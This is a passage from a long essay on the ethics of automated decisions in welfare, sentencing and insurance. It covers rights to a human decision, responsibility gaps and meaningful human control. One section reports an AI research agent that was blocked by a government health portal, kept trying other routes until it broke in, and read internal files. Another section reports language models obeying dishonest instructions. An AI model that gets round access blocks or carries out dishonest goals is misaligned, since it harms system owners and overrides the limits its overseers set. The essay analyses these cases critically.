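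Susienka's second premise also counts against many human decisions, because a caseworker who accepts a refusal in seconds doesn't bear its weight either. Susienka would probably agree, since she says a life-changing decision about another person ought not to leave anyone cold. On that view, people are owed a decision-maker with time and attention, and many never had one.

The second premise is also the one a critic is most likely to dispute. The critic could accept that claimants deserve respect but hold that respect lies in what an office does, which means listening, giving reasons and correcting its mistakes. A claimant who receives a refusal letter can't tell whether the official agonised over it. Susienka thinks this doesn't matter, because the official's attitude is part of what the claimant is owed.

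Susienka concedes that in an imperfect world the trade-offs may sometimes favour AI, and that people who have suffered biased treatment should be free to choose an AI judge. The second concession brings her conclusion closer to a right to a human decision on request than to a ban on machine decisions. She lists Huq as an advocate of such a right, but his article argues against it.

### Assessing each person as an individual

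Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues from individual justice, which requires someone to assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it with previous cases or generalising from them. A system that learns from past cases works by generalising, so it seems unable to do this. Binns concludes that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, raises a similar objection to predictive algorithms in court. She argues that their authority comes from knowledge of whole populations, while law has historically relied on careful evaluation of the individual.

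This argument appeals partly because of a concern about evidence. Huq borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screen is blue 90% of the time, so its owner, who is out of the room, can reasonably bet that it is blue now. A friend who walks past and sees a blue screen has a different kind of evidence, because she would have noticed if it had been another colour.

Suppose a council knows that nine out of ten cars parked overnight on a certain street have no permit. If it fined every driver who parked there, it would be right 90% of the time, but the drivers with permits could have done nothing to avoid the fine. Huq accepts that such statistical evidence weakens deterrence, since drivers have no reason to buy a permit if they will be fined anyway. He thinks this is a problem for the state and gives the individual no grounds for complaint. He seems to dismiss the individual's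 complaint too quickly, because people have an interest in being able to avoid a penalty by obeying the rules.

But the council can answer this complaint with a camera that reads each number plate and checks it against the list of permits. The evidence is then about the individual car, though no person has looked at it. A human official could still rely on statistics by fining drivers because of their street's reputation. Demanding individual evidence is therefore different from demanding that a human decide.

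Binns's definition is stricter because it rules out any generalising from earlier cases. Human judges may not meet it either. Courts follow precedent partly so that similar cases are decided alike, and a caseworker who accepts a hospital stay as an excuse relies on a general belief about what ill people can manage. She may also notice something that no earlier claim contained and ask whether it matters. That ability is valuable, but a language model that reads the whole file may have some of it.

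Susienka goes further and claims that probability gives no information about any individual case. This is hard to accept, because a surgeon who tells a patient that an operation succeeds for nine in ten people with his condition has told him something useful about his own prospects. The patient can reasonably object if the surgeon ignores how he differs from those people, and he could make the same objection to a machine.

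### A judge who could stand in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* that in a democracy, the people who judge should be open to judgement themselves. A juror decides whether to convict knowing that she could one day be the defendant, whereas an AI judge isn't exposed to its own decisions. Replacing jurors with machines would therefore end a form of self-rule, even if the machines reached better verdicts. They think courts won't be ready for AI judges until machines can also be put on trial.

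This exposure is often only formal. A wealthy judge is very unlikely to be charged with stealing food, and a healthy young caseworker may find it hard to imagine claiming disability benefit. Juries do better because they draw on a wider range of people, which may be why Brennan-Marquez and Henderson use the criminal jury as their central example.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, disputes the inference that judges must be human because those who judge should also be open to judgment. He regards role reversal as a means to further ends, which a society with AI judges might achieve in other ways. For example, the legislators who set an AI judge's rules could come before it, which would give them a reason to make the rules humane. But legislators, unlike jurors, think about defendants in general rather than facing a particular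 one. Making legislators subject to the AI judge may be enough if role reversal is meant to restrain harsh rules, but probably isn't if it is meant to make the judge identify with the accused.

### Questions with no factual answer

The security expert Bruce Schneier distinguishes decisions about facts from decisions about values. In *How to Define the Enduring Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025), he thinks people should use the most accurate tool for factual questions, such as whether a tumour is cancerous. But when one neighbour wants to play music and another wants quiet, no fact settles the conflict, so a machine's greater accuracy about the facts is no reason to let it decide. Schneier concludes that such judgements will probably remain with people.

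He still leaves machines a large role, suggesting that once people have worked out the rules, machines could apply them and send the hard cases back. Residents could vote for quiet after 11 p.m., for example, and let a noise meter enforce it. His argument therefore requires people to make the rules more clearly than it requires them to decide each case. But many decisions mix facts with values. A medical record may show that a claimant can sit for two hours a day, but someone still has to decide whether that counts as being able to work. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue more broadly, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

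Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, took the more absolute view in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that people ought not to give computers certain tasks, even if computers could perform them. He distinguished deciding, which a computer can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement. He argued that these tasks involve human problems that call for an understanding people gain only by living among other people, and that a computer's intelligence would remain alien to those problems however well it calculated.

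Weizenbaum explains why a correct answer might not be enough, but he doesn't say exactly which choices need this understanding. Susienka cites a similar view from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, that the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life of the person making it. This is persuasive when a friend gives advice about grief, but less so when a stranger decides a benefit claim, because the claimant usually knows nothing about the stranger's life.

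### The case for the more accurate decision

Huq examines several possible grounds for a right to a human decision and finds none sufficient. He doubts in particular that human decisions are more dignified. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger may assess someone's failings in a few minutes, often in public, and may dislike them. An automated system would not sneer at them or gossip about them. Huq points to Woebot, a therapy chatbot that some users find easier to talk to because they don't feel judged, and suggests that an automated interface might spare welfare claimants some of the stigma they face. He offers this only as a possibility, but it shows that concern for dignity can support either a human or an automated decision.

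Human decision-makers also disagree with one another. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein popularised the term "noise" for this in their 2021 book *Noise*, which collects evidence that professionals often decide similar cases differently. Huq gives an example from US federal courts. Sentencing guidelines, a simple kind of algorithm, bound judges until 2005, when the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. Differences in sentencing between judges then rose sharply, and in some jurisdictions almost doubled.

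If judges hear similar mixes of cases, differences between their average sentences can't come from the merits of individual defendants. Suppose one judge's sentences average 30 months and her colleague's average 42. Defendants who get the second judge receive sentences a year longer on average through bad luck. Other changes after 2005 may have contributed to the rise in these differences, and binding guidelines can be consistent by treating different people alike. Still, anyone who wants human sentencing for the sake of individual justice has to account for sentences that depend on which judge hears the case.

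Mistakes harm people too. If the benefits office went back to human deciders, it would make 500 more errors a month. If half of those were wrongful refusals, 250 more people would lose money they were entitled to, and each of them could ask why protecting somebody else's dignity justified their loss. Huq mentions that Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from the community, the city dropped it in 2018 and went back to having people choose, and they found defective pipes far less often.

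Huq also cites a study by Berk, Sorenson and Barnes of arraignments for domestic violence, where a court decides whether to release the accused. Letting a machine lead these decisions could have cut repeat offending from 20% to 10%. That would have spared many victims, but we can't tell from these figures how many more people the machine would have detained. Huq notes that other researchers question whether anyone can predict an individual's violence.

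Defenders of human decisions can reply that upholding rights often means accepting some harm, and that countries keep jury trials without proof that juries are the most accurate method. This is a fair answer when people make only slightly more errors than the machine. It becomes weaker as the machine's advantage grows, and neither Susienka nor Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say how many avoidable errors would be too many for their argument to hold.

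Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that automation can make citizens freer and more equal. They draw on theories in which people are unfree when someone else dominates them, even if that person treats them well. An official with discretion over a claimant's income has this kind of power, and an automated rule removes it. But someone else then writes the rule and sets its thresholds, so the claimant may depend on a software manager instead, unless voters or courts can control that manager.

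Huq's alternative is a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the system should not rely on flawed training data and should meet its industry's usual standards of performance. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up his position as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. He limits this right to tasks that suit machines, by which he means predictions from plenty of past data. In 2020 he thought machines could not make decisions with an ethical element, and would not be able to for the foreseeable future. He and Susienka therefore disagree mainly about large programmes such as welfare, where each decision involves both prediction and moral weighing.

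### Mercy for the hospital patient

The claimant who missed a deadline because he was in hospital seems to need mercy, which may be especially hard to automate. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. In a February 2026 lecture, Kiel Brennan-Marquez contrasted justice, which concerns what people deserve, with mercy, which is by definition undeserved and which legal rules can't fully explain, according to UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

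On this definition, though, the hospital patient is probably asking for equity in Aristotle's sense, not mercy. He had a good reason for being late, so excusing him would give him what he deserves. A claimant who forgot the deadline, and who will lose his home if the office refuses him, would be asking for mercy.

A machine could excuse the patient if the office gave it a hospital exception or a general "good cause" clause. The machine might apply the clause badly, but so might a caseworker, and the office could compare the two on past claims.

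The forgetful claimant is a harder case. The office might tell the machine to waive the deadline whenever refusal would make someone homeless. The claimant would keep his home, but anyone in his position would now be entitled to the waiver, so it would no longer be mercy in the strict sense. If the office instead told the machine to waive one late claim in a hundred at random, the waivers would be undeserved but would show no compassion. This supports the view that mercy can't be automated, but it also suggests that this matters more to some people than to others. A claimant who needs rent money may not mind whether he gets it through mercy or a hardship rule, while a prisoner may care a great deal that another person chose to forgive him.

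Philosophers disagree about whether officials should show mercy. *Mercy in Context* quotes Jeffrie Murphy, who called it "a vice—a product of morally dangerous sentimentality", and Dan Markel, who thought it unfair to both victim and offender. Martha Nussbaum and Antony Duff are among those who defend mercy. The critics' worry also applies to the benefits office, because a caseworker may be more merciful to claimants who write well or remind her of her brother.

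Huq considers mercy a poor basis for a right because nobody is entitled to it. But a prisoner with no right to a pardon can still have a right to ask for one. Mercy can therefore justify keeping a person who has the power to grant it, and letting anyone ask that person for it after the machine has decided. It doesn't require a person to make the original decision.

### What a fine, a claim and a sentence call for

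The arguments ask for different things in the three test decisions. The table gives the most that each seems able to support.

| Reason | Parking fine | Disability claim | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone should bear the weight | Nothing, as the stakes are too low | A human decider for refusals | A human decider |
| People deserve individual assessment | An explanation with evidence about this car | A human appeal, with a chance to add facts | A human decider |
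| Judges should be open to judgement | Human rule-makers | A human appeal | A human decider, with a jury for the verdict |
| Values conflict | Human rule-makers | Human rule-makers, and an appeal in hard cases | A human decider |
| Avoidable errors wrong people | A machine, with audits | A machine, with an appeal if it reduces errors | Forecasts or guidelines that limit the judge |

For most parking fines, a photograph, the time and the rule are enough explanation. But if a driver stopped illegally because her passenger was having a seizure, and the system has no category for that, an explanation doesn't help her. She needs a way to present a reason that nobody foresaw. At little cost, the council could let software settle the common excuses and pass the unusual ones to a person.

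Disability claims pose the hardest choice, because the stakes are high and there are thousands of them. An automatic approval seems to wrong nobody, so Susienka's argument applies mainly to refusals. Her two examples, a life sentence and a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, are both bad news for the person concerned. If the machine proposed refusing 2,000 of the 10,000 claims, caseworkers who spent ten minutes on each proposed refusal would need about 330 hours a month, a fifth of the time it would take to decide every claim by hand.

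Huq would object that human review may add more errors than it removes, and that the office should test the whole system instead. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. The error was discovered only when one conscientious official looked into it. Huq thinks the important question is whether the system was flawed, since every system makes some mistakes. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions in addition to general regulation.

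Appeals can meet Huq's objection because the people who appeal aren't a random sample. Suppose 250 of the 2,000 refusals are wrong, and 400 people appeal, including 150 of those wrongly refused. Officials reverse 100 of the 150 wrong refusals and 20 of the 250 correct ones. The office's total errors fall from 500 to 420, although the same officials might have increased the total if they had reviewed every claim. All 20 new errors are wrongful payments, an imbalance that Huq warns about, but an office that considers wrongful refusals worse could accept it.

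The other 100 people who were wrongly refused never appeal, and some of them may be too ill to do so. This is a reason to have a person check refusals before they go out, at least for claimants known to be vulnerable. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that debates about oversight concentrate on the professional who uses the system, when the central question is whether the person subject to a decision can understand, question and reshape it. A right of appeal doesn't give that ability to a claimant who is too ill to use it. Some claimants, though, would rather describe an embarrassing condition to a machine than to a stranger, so the office could offer a human decider without imposing one.

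In the prison case, almost every argument supports having a human decide. Even Huq, who thinks machines suit the predictions that judges use in sentencing, would not give them decisions with a moral element, and the length of a sentence depends on how much blame and punishment a crime deserves. People still disagree about how far a judge may depart from a forecast or a guideline. She could choose a sentence within a set range and give written reasons whenever she goes outside it. A person would then bear responsibility for the decision, and the sentence would depend less on which judge the defendant got. A merciful judge might still struggle to write reasons that didn't apply equally to the next defendant.

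## Who is responsible when an automated decision does harm?

A judge who passes a cruel sentence is clearly to blame for it. The hospital patient whose claim the benefits office refused has no one so obvious to blame. Several people and a machine helped cause the refusal, but causing a harm isn't enough to deserve blame for it.

A person is usually to blame for a harm only if they had control over what happened and knew what was at stake. A nurse who gives the wrong drug because a pharmacist mislabelled the bottle had control but didn't know about the error. A passenger who sees the car drifting off the road knows the danger but can do very little about it.

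Ignorance and loss of control don't excuse people who brought them on themselves. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he is still to blame for the crash because he chose to drink and then drive. Much of the argument about automated decisions is over whether somebody made an earlier choice like this.

### Matthias's gap

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that the operating manual determines who is responsible for an ordinary machine. The manual describes what the machine will do, and by running it the operator accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible for the flaw. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

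This arrangement fails for a machine that learns, because its behaviour depends partly on what it encounters after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines an office tower with lifts that learn from its traffic. One day they leave an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The operator gave no command to ignore him. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will fall in the long run, but it couldn't have predicted what the lifts would do that day. Neither had enough control to deserve blame, and Matthias calls such a case a responsibility gap.

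Two features of learning systems make the problem hard to solve through better engineering. Engineers can read the rules in an older, rule-based program and correct a bad one, but a neural network stores its learning in the strengths of its connections, so they have to infer what it has learned by testing it. And a system that learns by trial and error while in use must make some errors to improve, so a mistake doesn't prove that anyone built it badly.

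The second feature matters less for a system that stops learning before its release. The benefits office could test such a system on thousands of old claims and learn a lot about its typical mistakes, but might still be unable to explain a particular one.

Matthias also considered having an expert check the machine's output. One of his examples is software that looks for lung cancer cells in places without a senior pathologist. He says nobody would need the software if an expert were available to check every result. Benefits offices have people who can check, but automation saves money largely by giving them less time to check.

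### Blaming the people who chose the risk

Some critics reply that there is no responsibility gap, because the people who build and deploy a learning system know it will make mistakes. Managers at the benefits office can't predict which claims the system will get wrong, but they can predict that it will get about 500 wrong a month. They therefore have both knowledge and control when they decide to switch it on.

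This is convincing when the risk was unreasonable. Suppose an extra check would prevent 50 wrongful refusals a month at a cost of £2,000, or £40 each. If the managers know this and decide against the check, they are to blame for those refusals in much the same way as the drunk driver is for the crash.

An automated system can do harm even when everyone took reasonable care. The developers might test it thoroughly, and the managers might pay for checks and appeals, yet one wrongful refusal still gets through and a claimant loses his home. The managers owe him a justification for running that risk. If they have a good one, it is hard to see why he should resent them.

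Matthias partly anticipated this reply. He accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings, but he treats that as separate from responsibility for what the lifts did on one occasion. He also describes a technician on Earth who loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is to blame, and society spreads the cost through taxes or insurance.

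Harm that occurs even though everyone took care may therefore be an ordinary accident, of the kind people have always had to live with. But the technician lost one vehicle, whereas the office can expect hundreds of errors every month. The office needs to keep showing that the risk is worth taking, especially if the errors keep affecting the same kind of claimant.

The reply also assumes that somebody chose the risk. In a large organisation, one person may choose the data, another the threshold and a third the staffing, without any of them seeing the overall danger. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and it is much older than AI. In such cases it may be fairer to blame the organisation, which could have arranged for someone to look at the overall danger.

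### More than one gap

Matthias was mostly concerned with blame, but philosophers have since distinguished three other kinds of responsibility that can be missing. There may be no one who can explain the decision to the person it harmed. Public officials may be unable to account for the system to a court, a parliament or the voters. The people who work on the system may not see preventing harm as part of their job.

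These problems need different remedies. A record of the facts that led to each refusal would help a caseworker explain it to the claimant, even if nobody deserved blame. Publishing error rates would help the office answer to the public, but the hospital patient would learn nothing from them about his own case. Assigning a named engineer to look for clusters of bad refusals would protect future claimants, and the office could do this without first deciding who was at fault for past refusals.

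The distinction makes the problem more manageable, because an office can fix most of it without finding someone to blame. The gap in blame remains, though. A claimant who has received an explanation, an apology and his money may still feel that somebody ought to be blamed, even though there may be nobody who deserves it.

### Taking responsibility without being at fault

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame him, but we would think less of him if he felt no worse about it than a bystander. People often accept a special connection to harm they caused innocently. They apologise, help and try to put things right.

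Some philosophers think this could fill the responsibility gap in automated decisions. The director of the benefits office, for example, could announce that she will answer for every refusal, whether or not she could have prevented it. She would apologise for mistakes, explain them, reopen cases and pay compensation. The patient would get most of what he needs and know whom to ask for it.

Her promise can't make her deserve blame, though. If she did everything that could reasonably be asked of her, resenting her is a mistake even if she volunteers for it. The approach also needs a volunteer with enough power to put things right. If the director instead tells a caseworker to "own" the outcomes, the caseworker gets the complaints without the budget or authority to deal with them. The law can avoid relying on volunteers by making the organisation pay regardless of fault.

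### Gaps worth having

John Danaher, another philosopher, has argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome when the choice is tragic, meaning that every option wrongs somebody. Suppose two patients need the only available ventilator. A doctor who chooses between them may feel guilty for years, and the dead patient's family may hate her. If the hospital lets a machine apply a rule that people have agreed on in advance, nobody has to carry that burden. Susienka would object that the two patients are owed someone who carries it.

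Danaher's argument is most plausible for choices that are unavoidable. The hospital patient's refusal wasn't one of them, because someone who read his notes could have prevented it. Organisations may also automate unpleasant decisions to escape blame, and then describe the results as nobody's fault.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025) gives some support to this worry. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so lying about a low roll earned them more. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, about 75% when they had to give a machine explicit rules for reporting, and only 12% to 16% when they could set the machine a goal anywhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

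Setting a goal let people benefit from a lie without telling one or explicitly asking for one. In further experiments, language models also carried out fully dishonest instructions much more often than human agents did. The stakes were small, and an official with a reputation to lose might behave better than an anonymous volunteer. But someone who chooses "maximum profit" in this task has a good idea of what will happen and could easily choose otherwise, so she meets both conditions for blame even though the machine told the lie.

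### An act that no person chose

In June 2026, one of OpenAI's research agents had the task of gathering public information about spending on medicine. When the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, blocked its requests, the agent tried other approaches until it got in, according to The Irish Times' *Humans must always be responsible for AI* (2026). There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agent to do this.

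Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports, in a timeline drawn from documents tabled in parliament, that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Once inside the Medicare portal, it read some internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

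Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. In an opening statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), he said the company's models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to". He called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He also said OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, would monitor training more closely and would report future breaches immediately.

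The breach seems to fit Matthias's gap, but the Irish Times columnist disagrees. He argues that people at OpenAI chose the assignment and designed the guardrails, so blaming the agent is like blaming a bullet for a shooting. The comparison is a little unfair, because a bullet goes where someone points it. In Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*, Loris Degioanni, an executive at the security company Sysdig, says that people give an agent its goals and tools, but the agent decides how to reach those goals.

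Whether OpenAI's staff are to blame for the breach therefore depends on what they should have foreseen. The columnist thinks nobody should have been surprised that a system built to achieve objectives went around an obstacle. If he is right, running it with weak safeguards was careless. But OpenAI's best-known incident, in which its agents hacked the technology company Hugging Face, happened in July, too late to serve as a warning in June. The Australian government has published only the recommendations from its review of the breach (Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026), so outsiders can't yet judge how foreseeable it was.

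OpenAI's conduct afterwards is much easier to judge. The company says it discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, and it took another 30 days to tell the government (Stone, 2026, *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*). Its email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the formal notice, HeadTopics reports in *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*.

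People who knew about the breach decided when and how to report it, so they meet both conditions for blame. Kwon accepted this when he told the inquiry that the response was "not good enough" and that it is better to inform people early, even with partial information. In apologising, he also took responsibility for an act that nobody at the company had chosen, and gave Australian politicians someone to question.

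Criminal law is harder to apply to the breach itself. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the AI researcher Toby Walsh calls for a prosecution, while a lawyer explains why offences that require intent are poorly suited to AI agents. The government is considering a "failure to prevent" offence. Such offences usually punish an organisation for lacking reasonable safeguards, even if nobody there intended the harm. The new offence would put the argument about chosen risks into law. OpenAI is not expected to face a penalty for this breach, which the prime minister described as minor.

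### The moral crumple zone

People can also blame someone who had very little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that is designed to crush in a collision and protect the people inside. She argues that the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

One of Elish's examples is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a crew who had been monitoring the flight suddenly had to fly by hand. They stalled the plane, and everyone on board died. The pilots made serious mistakes, but an account that blames only them leaves out the design choices that put them in that position. Bainbridge had warned about this sort of handover in 1983.

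The reviewers in the benefits office are in a similar position. A reviewer who spends a minute on each claim and catches 30% of the errors misses about 50 a month. Checking all of her roughly 1,430 monthly claims properly, at ten minutes each, would take about 238 hours, far more than a full-time month. An office that disciplined her for missing those 50 errors would be blaming her for not doing checks she had no time to do.

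The nearest person can still be to blame. A reviewer who has ten minutes for a claim, sees a doctor's note in the file and doesn't bother to open it has no such excuse. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator has to find out how much time, information and authority the reviewer really had, because her signature on the decision doesn't show this.

A responsibility gap can also produce a crumple zone. If people can't find anyone who meets the conditions for blame, they may be tempted to blame whoever handled the decision last instead.

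### How the design of a job changes felt responsibility

Reviewers may feel less responsible as a machine takes away their choices. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't blame me* with 274 people who watched ten videos of a delivery drone in flight. In each video the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions from a menu or reject them all. Some participants could choose any of the six, while for others a simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one.

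In the first nine videos, the AI always left the right action available, but in the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their own responsibility, the AI's and its developer's on a scale from one to seven.

Participants with only one available action felt clearly less responsible than those with more. They also felt that they knew less and had done less to cause the crash. Among participants with two, four or six actions, the number of actions made no significant difference to how responsible they felt. Restricting people to one action had a large effect, accounting by a standard measure for about 36% of the variation in participants' ranked answers.

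The lost responsibility didn't move to the developer, whose rating stayed about the same in all four groups. The results for the AI are less clear, because the paper's summary reports no change in its rating but the detailed results include a significant difference between participants who had one action and those who had six.

Accuracy improved only when participants had a single action to choose from, so the design that prevented the most crashes also made people feel least responsible. Faas and colleagues suggest that designers can safely remove bad options as long as they leave the person a meaningful choice. They warn against offering a fake choice, such as a single good action beside an obviously bad one. Participants could always reject every action but rarely did, probably because that wouldn't have saved the drone.

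The participants probably had little experience of flying drones, and nothing real was at stake. The experiment also measured how responsible people felt, which can differ from how responsible they were. A caseworker might feel innocent after ignoring an obvious error, or guilty about one she could not have caught. But felt responsibility probably affects how carefully people check for errors, and a caseworker whose only practical option is to click "accept" is in much the same position as the participants who had only one action available.

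### A nursing-home denial and its chain

Disputes over nH Predict show how hard it can be to find the person who made a decision. The tool compares a patient with earlier patients to estimate how long she will need care after leaving hospital. *Denied by AI* (2023), by the STAT reporters Casey Ross and Bob Herman, describes the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. The tool estimated that she could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although her medical notes recorded that she was in severe pain and couldn't dress herself or use the toilet without help. A judge later found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of further care.

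Walter was insured by Security Health Plan and isn't a party to the main court case about nH Predict, which concerns UnitedHealth. The families of two patients who had died brought that case in 2023, according to the Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Both patients had been members of Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public insurance scheme for older people. Their families allege that UnitedHealth used the tool, which its subsidiary naviHealth developed, to refuse care wrongly and override doctors.

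UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It has publicly described the tool as a guide to the care a patient may need, and in court it said the plaintiffs' questions about the tool's developers were based on a "faulty premise". In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (2026), the magistrate judge in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota wrote in March 2026 that the parties could argue this point later, and nobody has yet proved in the case that the tool made any decisions.

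The surviving claims are narrower than the public argument about AI. Federal law displaced several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims, but the court let them sue for breach of contract and of the accompanying duty of good faith. UnitedHealth stated in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the legal question is whether it followed those terms. The company could therefore be liable even if no individual deserves blame, and it could win despite some bad decisions if physicians did make them.

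The March order also shows roughly how many people stood between the tool and a patient. The judge required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about most of them.

| Who | Their part in a denial | What UnitedHealth had to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of nH Predict | Designing the tool | Their names, the tool's goals and whether they meant it to supplant physicians' decisions |
| Managers who acquired naviHealth | Bringing the tool into the business | Plans for using naviHealth on these claims, and the savings they expected |
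| AI Review Board | Overseeing the tool | The members' names and records of their reviews |
| Care coordinators | Recommending what care a patient should get | Records of evaluations, pay and discipline since November 2017 |
| Medical directors | Deciding whether to end coverage | The same records, and who they were |

UnitedHealth said thousands of current and former employees had taken part in decisions to issue notices ending coverage, but it had identified only the medical directors who reviewed the named plaintiffs' claims. The judge called this insufficient. She did not make the company disclose the tool's source code, data or medical guidelines, because she wasn't persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. The plaintiffs may learn more about what managers wanted from the tool than about why it produced a particular date.

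The order also mentions a US Senate report that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is a reason to investigate, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the tool's effect from that of new managers, targets or staff.

The case has moved slowly. In May 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota reset the deadlines for evidence on whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of a whole class of patients (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). UnitedHealth then asked to add a "filed-rate" defence, which generally stops courts from awarding damages if that would mean second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that the deadline for new defences had passed more than a year earlier (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants'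 Motion*, 2026). On 1 September the court allowed UnitedHealth to add the defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. It had not yet decided whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where campaigners worried that a soldier might press a button without understanding what it would do. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned the idea into two tests.

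The first condition, tracking, is that a system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. If those facts change in a way that calls for a different decision, the system should make a different decision. The second condition, tracing, is that an outcome can be traced to at least one person, involved in the system's design or use, who understood what the system could do and recognised that others could fairly hold her responsible for its effects.

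Neither test requires a person to approve every decision. A fully automatic system could pass both if it responded to the right reasons and a well-informed person had taken charge of it, while a system with a human in the loop could still fail both. In the benefits office, the hospital stay made no difference to the result, so the refusal fails the tracking test if the officials who wrote the deadline would have wanted to excuse patients.

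In a nursing-home case, the relevant reason for paying is that the patient still needs care, so tracking requires the decision to change if she turns out to be in more pain than expected or unable to walk. Walter's denial seems to have failed this test, since her notes contained facts like these and payment stopped anyway. An investigator applying the test to UnitedHealth would want to know how often medical directors departed from the tool's predicted dates, and whether they did so for patients whose recovery had gone badly. If nearly every denial fell on the predicted date regardless of the patient's notes, the decisions weren't tracking medical need.

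If managers had wanted to save money and the tool had helped them do it, the system would still have tracked their reasons very well. The tracking test is therefore useful here only once someone has decided whose reasons count. UnitedHealth partly settled this in its own policy documents by promising that clinical staff would make the decisions, which implies that clinical reasons should govern them.

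Tracing raises a different difficulty, because the people who understand the tool may not be the people who know about the patient. A developer could understand the tool's typical errors without hearing of the patient, while a medical director could read her file without knowing how the tool produced the predicted date. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only one suitable person anywhere in the chain, so a senior manager who understood the tool's limits and accepted responsibility for its use could be enough. That standard is fairly easy to meet, and it wouldn't necessarily give the patient anyone who could explain her denial.

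The result depends on which account is true. If UnitedHealth is right, a physician read each file and made her own decision, using the prediction as one piece of information. The denial would then pass the tracing test, provided that she understood how the tool could mislead her, and it would probably pass the tracking test too. If the plaintiffs are right, the decisions followed the tool whatever the files contained, and they would fail the tracking test. Even then there might be no responsibility gap, because the denials could be traced to managers who knew how the tool was being used and could have stopped it. The medical directors who signed the denials would risk becoming the crumple zone.

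## When is trust in an automated decision warranted?

Frances Walter could not inspect the tool that predicted when she would be ready to leave her nursing home. Few people can check an automated decision about themselves, so they must decide how far to trust the organisation behind it. Staff who use the tool must decide how far to rely on it, and the public must decide whether it wants machines doing this kind of work.

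These questions can have different answers. The caseworker in the benefits office can have good reason to rely on the system even when the claimant has little reason to trust the office. A voter might welcome automation in welfare and still think this office runs it badly. Most research on over-reliance is about staff, as Ji points out, so it can't settle whether the claimant's trust is warranted.

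### Calibrated trust in the benefits office

Suppose again that the system gets 500 of 10,000 claims wrong, and that caseworkers catch 30% of those errors and wrongly override 2% of its correct recommendations. Every claim then falls into one of four groups.

| | Caseworker accepts | Caseworker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| System is right | 9,310 claims (justified reliance) | 190 claims (under-reliance) |
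| System is wrong | 350 claims (over-reliance) | 150 claims (justified override) |

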